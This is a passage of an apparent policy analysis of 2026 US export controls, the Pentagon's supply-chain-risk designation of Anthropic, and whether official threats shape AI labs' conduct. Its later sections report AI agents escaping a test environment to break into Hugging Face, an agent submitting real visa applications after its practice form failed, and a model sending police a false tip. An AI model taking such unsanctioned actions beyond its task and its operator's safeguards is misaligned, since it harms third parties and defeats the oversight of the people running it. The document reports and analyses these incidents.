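Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, filed its case in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* reports that Lutnick was among the defendants.

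Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for many US sanctions. On ECRA, it argued that using a model in the cloud is not a release, a position that BIS's opinions support.

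The claim under IEEPA was harder to make. That law bars controls on "informational materials," and Legion argued that the order violated this limit. The Harvard Law Review essay says Fable 5 and its answers are arguably such materials. But Lutnick had relied on ECRA and the EAR, and the essay notes that the EAR have no equivalent limit.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which removed the order Legion wanted the court to cancel. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported. Courts usually dismiss a case when there is nothing left to undo, but they make an exception for short-lived government actions that are likely to affect the same party again. Although Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back, Legion would still have had to show a reasonable chance of losing access again to qualify for the exception.

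### Strong and weak uses

The government's legal case for export controls is strongest when a copy of something leaves the country. BIS can require a license to send unpublished weights abroad and set conditions on who may use the copy there. A published rule would be the safest way to impose these requirements, but a letter to one lab could also work if BIS identified a risky shipment or customer.

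BIS could also stop a lab from serving a known Chinese military-intelligence agency. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts the support Americans can give such agencies, and support can include services, so the government would not have to prove that API access is an export. Mayer Brown does not list that section among the grounds Lutnick cited.

The legal basis for export controls on a lab's foreign employees is fairly strong if the employees read unpublished source code. The controls are probably also valid for employees who work directly with weights, though no court has tested this. BIS could plausibly treat particular answers from a model as exports if they contain controlled technology, but it would have to specify the technology.

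The legal basis for export controls is weakest for the kind of order that shut down Fable 5, which required a license for any foreigner to use a model on an American server. It is especially weak for foreigners inside the United States, because they receive neither the model's source code nor, in most cases, any controlled technology. The House's version of the Remote Access Security Act would give BIS much firmer authority over foreign users both inside and outside the country. Under current law, a lab would have good arguments against another such order, but it might lose its foreign customers for months before a court ruled.

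## Can the government punish an AI company for not cooperating?

Even when the law lets officials restrict a company, the Constitution limits their reasons for doing so. They may restrict a dangerous product or stop buying from a supplier they don't trust, but they may not use those powers to punish a company for its opinions. A refusal to cooperate is harder to classify because it is often both a business decision and a statement of principle. In 2026, two federal courts considered Anthropic's refusal to cooperate with the Pentagon and reached opposite results. Michael wrote the memorandum at the center of both cases.

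### How the talks between Michael and Amodei broke down

The military began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for almost two years the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

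In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses." Michael and Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to early March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

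The dispute also became public through news reports, a long essay by Amodei and his interview with the New York Times. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

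### The measures and Michael's memorandum

On the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label on X and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon, a military contractor, from selling Anthropic computing power. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this wider ban.

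The formal designations of 3 March were narrower. Hegseth relied on two statutes: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress first passed in 2010, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under the older law, he barred Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

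Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced the result. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. The military would then be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party."

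Michael also explained why he thought a contract dispute had become a security threat. He wrote that Anthropic had insisted on limits stricter than the law, claimed a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He also complained that its leaders had questioned a military use of Claude that the existing terms allowed. Some of these complaints concern Anthropic's conduct as a supplier, but the one about the press concerns its speech, and that complaint hurt the government most in court.

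### Judge Lin's order

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on 9 March. The case is *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on most claims on 27 August.

To prove unlawful retaliation, a company must show that the First Amendment protected what it did, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from continuing, and that the protected activity was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same thing anyway, but showing that it lawfully could have is not enough.

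Lin found that Anthropic's public arguments about military AI were protected speech, even though they arose from a contract negotiation. The government did not dispute that its measures would discourage others from speaking, so the main question was the government's motive. In their posts, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Trump called it a "radical left, woke company." Michael's memorandum cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in government records from before the dispute became public.

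Officials had also acted as if they did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur. Hegseth had considered forcing the company to keep supplying Claude. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

The government replied that it was reacting to Anthropic's contract terms and would have judged the risk the same if the company had refused privately. The best evidence for this is Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February, which tied the label to whether Anthropic would accept the Pentagon's terms, two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin gave more weight to the press coverage before the ultimatum and to the two years in which the same restrictions had caused no alarm. Her conclusion is most convincing for the bans of 27 February,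 which went far beyond what the Pentagon needed to replace a supplier. It is less certain for the narrower designation, because the Pentagon might have wanted to exclude a supplier that rejected its terms even if nobody had spoken to a reporter.

Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process. Under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, the Constitution requires a fair procedure when the government damages a company's reputation and also takes away a legal right or status. The label marked Anthropic as a potential saboteur, and the measures took away its right to compete for federal work. Lin found no evidence of an emergency that would have excused the government from telling Anthropic its reasons and letting it respond before acting.

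Giving Anthropic a chance to respond could have changed the assessment, because Michael's main fear was mistaken. He told the court on 17 March that the company might shut Claude off during an operation, but Anthropic cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. In his second declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from future versions.

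The 2010 statute gave Anthropic another ground for its challenge. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not given milder measures the serious consideration the law requires. The Pentagon's rules assign the risk assessment to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

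Lin did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. The Pentagon could choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

### Trust and military control

Part of the government's case did not depend on Michael's mistake about remote access. At a hearing on 30 July its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. If tests cannot rule out hidden behavior, the buyer has to trust whoever trained the model. The military also replaces its models often, and each new version gives the supplier another chance to change something.

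That is a serious concern, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government cited Anthropic's behavior to show that it was a greater risk. Michael said that in December Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call for permission if it needed an exception to a red line during an operation. An executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation, though Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it. Lin thought these incidents fell far short of suggesting sabotage.

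The argument about military control is stronger. Hegseth said that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces operate. A general could reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose terms might rule out a lawful order. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin allowed, but it isn't a reason for the housing finance agency to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's opposite conclusion

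Anthropic had to challenge the designation under the 2018 law separately, in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation during the case. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the harm of having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). They also thought Anthropic had not shown that the label was chilling its speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But they agreed that Anthropic had raised substantial challenges and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, so they sped up the case.

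At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice in Anthropic's conduct despite Michael's memorandum, and called the designation "a spectacular overreach." Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas was more concerned about future models. He suggested that what Anthropic could do to the current model hardly mattered, since the military would need a very different one within three months.

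Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao upheld the designation on 25 September, and Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to build Claude into the Pentagon's systems posed a risk the law covers. On the free speech claim, the majority found that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to agree to contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to Contract Terms, Not Its Speech* (2026).

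Lin and the judges in Washington disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures under different statutes. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product, so the government did not have to call Anthropic an adversary. The Washington judges reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin also considered Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. The two courts also disagree about why Hegseth acted on 3 March. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the majority in Washington thought he was responding to its refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms.

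In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggested that it had different threats in mind. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also says Hegseth denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

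The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported in August that the government was expected to appeal her final ruling too. Anthropic has defeated the government-wide ban, the ban on its business partners and one of the two supply chain labels. The other label still stands, so Michael had an appeals court ruling to support him when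 he said in October that Anthropic's return was not up for discussion.

### From a supply chain label to an export control

When the government acts as a customer, courts give it more freedom to respond to what its contractors say, much as they do when it acts as an employer. But the government could not defend an export control as a choice of supplier. A BIS letter that stops a lab from serving people in Toronto is regulation, like Hegseth's attempt to control whom Anthropic's partners could do business with, and has nothing to do with what the government buys.

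But a lab would lose several of the arguments that worked for Anthropic. Lin found the designation arbitrary and the reasons for it pretextual under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Congress has exempted BIS's export decisions from review under that law. A lab would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or show that BIS had clearly exceeded its statutory powers. Proof of a retaliatory motive would therefore matter even more than in Anthropic's case.

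A due process argument would also be harder to make. The Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries, and a license requirement does not necessarily brand a company as disloyal. If a flaw in a model were giving attackers new abilities, officials would also have a better reason to act without notice than the Pentagon had. A lab's best reply might be the Washington appeals court's August ruling that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese company, notice and a chance to respond before labeling it a Chinese military company. A lab would have a similar claim if BIS both publicly called it a security risk and took away a legal status it already had.

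The outcome could also depend on where the lab sued. Lin's ruling does not bind other judges, but the appeals court's September decision binds federal trial judges in Washington unless the full court overturns it. A California lab could generally sue the federal government in its home state, where judges might give Lin's reasoning more weight.

### When a threat becomes unconstitutional

The government can violate the First Amendment by making a threat it never carries out. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission thanked one distributor in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what he had done about the listed publications. The commission could not punish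 anyone itself, but the Court held that its notices were unconstitutional censorship. Although Michael cannot impose export controls himself either, under *Bantam Books* that would not make it constitutional for him to threaten a lab with them over its speech.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. Some NRA-endorsed insurance did break New York law, and the Supreme Court said Vullo could enforce that law but could not use the threat of enforcement to suppress the NRA's advocacy. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed. To decide whether an official has made a coercive threat, courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target understood the remark as a threat,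 and whether the official mentioned consequences.

*Vullo* suggests that a real flaw in a model would not excuse every use of export controls. BIS could act on the flaw, but it could not offer to ignore the flaw if the lab's chief executive stopped criticizing the president.

Neither case bars officials from pressing companies to do things unrelated to speech. They may urge a lab to fix a bug and warn that they will use a lawful power if it doesn't. Most of what Michael wants, such as withdrawing a jailbroken model, falls into this category. A lab would have a stronger claim if officials also wanted it to change its public position on AI safety, or if they punished it for explaining why it had refused.

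### Two hypothetical letters

Suppose BIS tells a lab by letter that government testers found a way around the safeguards in its new model. Users can exploit the flaw to get help with cyberattacks that no other public model can provide, and there is evidence that a foreign military agency has tried to do so. BIS requires a license for specified users and promises to lift the requirement once the lab fixes the flaw.

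Another lab gets a letter because it will not give officials its internal records of failed safety tests. No law requires it to share them. BIS says it cannot trust a company that hides information and requires a license for every foreign user until the lab hands over the records.

The letter about the flaw is more likely to survive a legal challenge. The evidence is relevant to the risk that export law is meant to address, and the restriction ends when the danger does. Even if an official had also complained about the lab's chief executive, the government could plausibly show that it would have sent the same letter anyway. The lab could still argue that using a model over the internet is not an export, but that argument does not depend on why BIS acted.

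The lab could challenge the purpose of the letter about the records. Its refusal does not show that a foreign army is likely to misuse the model, and BIS would be using a power over exports to obtain documents that Congress has not required. The First Amendment also offers some protection against being forced to speak, though courts allow many laws that require companies to disclose facts. If the lab had publicly explained its refusal and officials had complained about the explanation, its case would start to resemble the one Lin decided.

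The government could still win. It would argue that officials cannot rule out a danger when the company holds the evidence, much as the Pentagon argued that it could not rely on an opaque model from a supplier it distrusted. Katsas and Rao accepted a version of that argument. A lab that refused quietly might also have trouble persuading a judge in Washington that BIS had punished its speech. If it failed, it would have to prove that BIS had clearly violated the export statute, which is difficult. BIS could improve its chances by asking only for records relevant to a specific foreign threat.

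### Michael's statements as evidence

A real letter might not give any reason, and the June letter to Anthropic didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. That leaves officials' comments as some of the best evidence of their motives. When a company brings a constitutional claim, a judge can often look beyond the agency's official file. Hegseth's and Trump's posts were in the Pentagon's file, but Lin also used evidence from outside it. She relied on a declaration in which Anthropic's head of policy described Hegseth's ultimatum, and she cited Michael's friendly email as further evidence that the stated reasons were a pretext.

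In the October interview Michael agreed that export controls are an appropriate way to keep companies in line. He also said the June controls followed quickly from Anthropic's refusal to withdraw its model. A lab could use both remarks to argue that the government treats export controls as a punishment. Michael also suggested that some companies call for regulation to hold back competitors. That remark might help a lab more, because it is about opinions that the First Amendment protects. If BIS restricted a lab's model soon after the lab's chief executive had called for new AI laws, the lab's lawyers would quote it.

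The interview would not be enough by itself. Michael described a refusal to take a model offline, which is mostly conduct, and he said the president would act if there were "a real issue." The phrase "in line" came from the interviewers. The government would add that Michael does not run the Commerce Department. A lab would need to connect him to the decision, for example with messages showing that he asked Lutnick for the letter. Courts can also discount hostile remarks when the government has a sound reason for its action. In *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld an executive order despite hostile talking points issued with it, because it thought the president would have signed the order anyway on national security grounds.

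Hostile statements would therefore damage the letter about the records more than the letter about the flaw. In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims and Hostile Posts*, Calvert (2026) criticizes officials for making flimsy security claims against companies and for attacking them on social media. Officials could avoid the second problem by keeping quiet, but BIS would still need evidence that a model was dangerous.

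## Has the threat of export controls changed what AI labs do?

The June controls changed what Anthropic did while they were in force. Michael's October claim also covered labs that have never received a letter from the Commerce Department. The best evidence that the threat influences those labs is that OpenAI limited the release of a new model about two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off two of its own. Labs have since given the government much of what it asked for, but they had other reasons to do so, and no lab appears to have come under export controls since June.

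### When a threat works

The expected cost of a punishment is its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. In the simplest account of deterrence, a lab gives in if this cost is greater than what it would gain by refusing. But officials might also restrict a lab that gives in, so the lab has to consider how much safer cooperation would make it. It has reason to cooperate if:

(probability of controls if it refuses − probability if it cooperates) × cost of controls > gain from refusing

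Suppose officials ask a lab to delay a new model for a month. Refusing would be worth $100 million to the lab, and export controls would cost it $1 billion. These figures and the probabilities below are illustrative.

| Conditions for controls | Probability if the lab refuses | Probability if it cooperates | Expected loss that cooperation avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 30% | 5% | $250 million |
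| Unclear | 30% | 25% | $50 million |
| Clear but rarely enforced | 12% | 1% | $110 million |

The lab is better off refusing only when the conditions are unclear. Cooperating then does little to protect it, so it may as well refuse and take the $100 million. A clear threat that officials rarely carry out works better than an unclear one that they carry out often.

Vagueness can also help officials, because a lab that does not know which refusal will provoke them may do more than they ask. But this works only if the lab believes cooperation will protect it, and the events of June gave labs reason to doubt that. HSF Kramer points out that Anthropic gave the government a preview of its model and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the government imposed controls anyway. Two days after the letter, while Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington to argue against it, Defense Secretary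 Pete Hegseth boasted that the Pentagon had thrown the company out "forever," Fortune reported.

Officials have also disagreed about what triggers the controls. Michael said they followed a refusal. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model," according to S&P Global. Agreeing to what officials ask would protect a lab if Michael is right, but a lab with a risky model could still face controls if Kessler is.

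The threat can backfire when the government relies on labs to report their own problems. Suppose a lab finds a jailbreak nobody else knows about. If it tells the government, it faces a 10% chance of controls. If it keeps quiet, officials have a 20% chance of finding out and would then impose controls 40% of the time, for an overall risk of 8%. Harsher controls increase the incentive to keep quiet. If controls would cost the lab $1 billion, keeping quiet reduces its expected loss by $20 million, and if they would cost $2 billion, by $40 million. Officials would do better to find more of the incidents that labs hide, or to be more lenient with labs that report their own incidents. If reporting led to controls only 2% of the time, it would be the safer choice for the lab.

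A lab also has to judge whether the government would keep controls in place for long. The June controls lasted less than three weeks, which might make another threat look weak. But the government lifted them only after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards.

### What labs did after the June letter

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order.

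Kessler's threat was easier to act on than Michael's because he specified that labs should offer their models for review before releasing them. But he was describing a tool that his own agency controls, and his belief that labs had acted on the threat is weak evidence that they had.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is better evidence. HSF Kramer cites reports from 25 June that the administration asked OpenAI to release the model first to a smaller group of approved organizations while officials evaluated security concerns. Spencer Fane writes that OpenAI then released it only to approved customers. No law required OpenAI to limit the release, and it presumably gave up some early sales by doing so. Both of Anthropic's models were still under controls when the reports appeared, so OpenAI could see the possible consequences of a dispute with the government.

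OpenAI might have agreed without that example. In April, before the White House says it made any threat, Anthropic chose to limit its first Mythos model to selected organizations. Labs therefore sometimes restrict models with strong cyber abilities out of their own concern. Still, officials had to ask OpenAI, which suggests it had planned a wider launch. The threat probably made it easier for OpenAI to agree, but neither law firm reports that officials mentioned export controls in their request.

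Anthropic made its June commitments to get its models back, which shows what controls can achieve once they are in force. Lutnick can reimpose the controls, so the company still has a reason to keep its commitments. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic also updated its privacy policy during the dispute to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the order. If Anthropic can tell which users are American, it would not have to shut a model down for everyone after another letter. Controls would then do less harm to Anthropic, but officials would also find them easier to use, since fewer Americans would complain.

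Labs also still take part in pre-release reviews. By November the NSA and Commerce's testing center were running these reviews under the June order, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Participation alone is weak evidence that the threat changed what labs do, because Anthropic had been sharing models with federal testers for nearly two years before June.

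It would be new for labs to accept the government's refusal to let them release a model. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, the voluntary review has come close to the licensing system that Trump's order disclaims. VandeHei does not name the models or explain why the labs complied. They may have feared another June letter, but they may also have held back models because NSA testers had found real dangers in them.

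### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose the main risks to their business, so Anthropic's offering documents give some idea of how seriously it takes the government's power over it. On 2 October, Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported its warning that government actions and attitudes toward it could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. The mention of attitudes is notable because it means Anthropic has to worry about whether officials like it, in addition to the new laws that most companies worry about.

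Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the offering, on 26 October, a week after Michael's interview appeared. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarizes the filing's warnings about China: future orders, laws or regulations could stop Anthropic from serving customers with links to China, require it to add technical controls on access, and limit where it deploys its models. A renewed letter from BIS could do all three.

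These warnings show that Anthropic considers the risk large enough to disclose, but not that it changed its behavior to avoid the risk. Lawyers also tend to list every danger they can think of. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that the same document mentions both the Pentagon dispute and possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

Anthropic's finances suggest that it could survive another shutdown like the one in June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. He also notes that its rapid growth slowed in the third quarter. The 18-day shutdown ended on the last day of the second quarter, so sales lost during it cannot explain the slowdown, though a loss of customer trust might have contributed.

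Mowshowitz's reading also suggests a limit on what the threat could achieve. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to speed up its own AI research with AI. On that view, it would gain far more by refusing to slow its research than by refusing to stagger one launch. Controls harsh enough to make it delay a launch by a month might not be harsh enough to make it give up its central business plan.

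### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, within weeks of the end of the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face, so the threat of export controls could have prevented the break-in only by making the company isolate its tests more carefully.

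OpenAI disclosed the break-in to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. It is less clear when the company first told US officials. European law at least arguably requires such reports, so it explains the disclosure to the AI Office better than American export controls do.

Members of Congress responded with bills. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act after hacks by rogue AI agents (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace the voluntary review of new models with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties. California sued OpenAI in November. There is no public sign that Commerce considered export controls on OpenAI's models.

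Michael could say this fits his account, because OpenAI disclosed the incident and did not refuse an order to withdraw a model. Export controls would also have been an odd response to something that happened in an internal test. But other labs might notice that a break-in at a real company led to no export controls, while two models had been shut down a month earlier over a jailbreak that revealed minor vulnerabilities. If worse harm does not make controls more likely, the threat gives labs little reason to spend more on preventing it.

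### Anthropic's October disclosures

Anthropic faced a test of the threat in October, when it disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public learned of it about five months after the first applications.

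The timing is clearer in another case. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took about two months to detect this, in late September, and then perhaps a week or two to tell the police, in early October. The police criticized the whole delay.

A penalty for late reporting most directly affects that last week or two. Anthropic would have had to monitor its tests better to shorten the two months. Lutnick's threat to reimpose controls gave the company some reason to do that, since it had promised in June to detect security risks proactively. But Anthropic may not have thought that promise covered a model that strayed onto a public website. Anthropic faced a more direct threat than any other lab, and it still missed the false tip for most of the summer.

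Officials reacted within days. The Super Intelligence Force warned about late notification and assigned Michael to design the reporting system. On 16 October the NSA and two other federal bodies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. They asked labs to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Stan reported that a White House official had named export controls as one possible penalty, but no restriction on Anthropic followed.

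The new practices define a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that undermine its operator's safeguards. Cases in which an agent acts mainly because an attacker tricked it do not count. The June controls followed a jailbreak, so labs deciding how much to reveal about a control incident still have no example of the government responding to one with export controls.

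Hoefer also warns that a candid report could help a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident, because it might record what failed and what engineers knew at the time. A lab therefore has reasons to keep quiet even if it expects no export controls.

### Since the interview

The government's main change since Michael's interview has been to offer labs some protection if they report incidents. At a White House meeting on 12 November, task force officials advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months, according to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). They argued that the old standards for taking action against companies might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information. The article calls this a reversal of October's warning that labs must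 report incidents or face unspecified consequences. Michael and Lutnick attended, according to Emergent, and Michael was still working with the labs on reporting protocols.

The administration is preparing to put the idea in a presidential memorandum. *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 7 December that agencies would review their policies so they could limit the liability of people and companies who voluntarily report security flaws or incidents. The plan covers incidents that the law does not require companies to disclose. Companies would still be responsible for repairing the damage and preventing a recurrence.

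This kind of leniency could make reporting the safer choice, but it may not cover the penalty Michael described. A limit on liability normally protects a company from fines or enforcement, whereas an is-informed letter imposes a license requirement for future exports. A lab that reported a serious jailbreak might therefore avoid a fine but still lose its foreign customers. The promise would be more useful if Commerce explained how it would treat a model whose developer had promptly reported a flaw.

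On 6 November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which aims to ensure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The chip rule that BIS issued later that month was aimed at China (Kurland 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*) and was not a response to American labs' conduct.

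No lab appears to have received another order like the one in June, but BIS's letters are private, so another could have gone unnoticed. An order to cut off the users of a popular model would be hard to hide, but the public might never learn about an order covering an unreleased model. The rejected models that VandeHei describes could include such cases, though he does not mention export controls or say when the models were rejected.

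### The pause in cryptography research

The labs' biggest concession since the summer may concern research. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

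Wheatley (2026) reports in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that Anthropic stopped in October and the other two in November, although VandeHei considers it unclear whether all three did. Wheatley cites a source who said Anthropic's researchers were extremely frustrated, partly because Chinese labs might catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic later said they had added guardrails to stop their internal and public systems from being used to find flaws in cryptography.

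Anthropic's pause began in the month of Michael's interview, but the timing is weak evidence that his threat caused it. Discussions about the research had begun in the summer, and the labs raised the subject themselves. They also had good reasons of their own to be careful, since they depend on encryption to protect their customers' data, and a lab whose work helped thieves or foreign spies break it would face lawsuits and public anger. Neither VandeHei nor Wheatley reports that officials threatened export controls.

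The NSA is now considering whether to require private researchers to get security clearances before continuing such work. It also wants the first look at any new code-breaking discoveries. If the agency were confident that labs would keep complying with informal requests, it would have less reason to want formal rules.

### Other reasons to cooperate

Labs were already under pressure from several sources when Michael spoke. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused to shield them from liability, telling them "we cannot absolve you of responsibility." A lab that expects lawsuits has reason to fix its safeguards and document its mistakes, whatever BIS does. Public alarm was also growing before the interview, and it helps explain why companies signed the White House accord that month.

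Anthropic had a commercial reason to disclose its models' mistakes in October. It was about to sell shares, and investors could have sued if the visa applications had become public afterward. It disclosed the mistakes less than three weeks before publicly filing its registration document. The company also has a long-standing policy of publishing research on its models' failures, so it might have disclosed these even if it hadn't been about to sell shares.

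The threat of export controls explains OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6 fairly well, because officials made a specific request about who could use a model, no law required OpenAI to agree, and a competitor had just lost access to its customers. It explains much less about how labs handle accidents, because lawsuits, investors and European regulators give them separate reasons to disclose them.

No lab appears to have openly refused an official request about a model since June. The threat of export controls may have worked without having to be carried out, as Michael could argue, or officials may have asked only for things labs were willing to give. It would be easier to tell which if officials asked for something a lab badly wanted to keep, such as the research that Anthropic told investors it needs to stay ahead of its rivals.

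## Which risks can export controls not reach, and what do they cost?

Export controls govern what reaches foreign countries and foreign persons, but an AI model can also do a great deal of harm in the United States. The June order shut down two models for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from its foreign ones. As a result, the order affected more people than the law covers and caused greater losses.

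### Five ways a model could cause harm

Even if BIS required a license before any foreign person could use the San Francisco lab's best model, and courts accepted that using a model is an export, the control would clearly apply to only one of five dangers, the theft of the model's weights.

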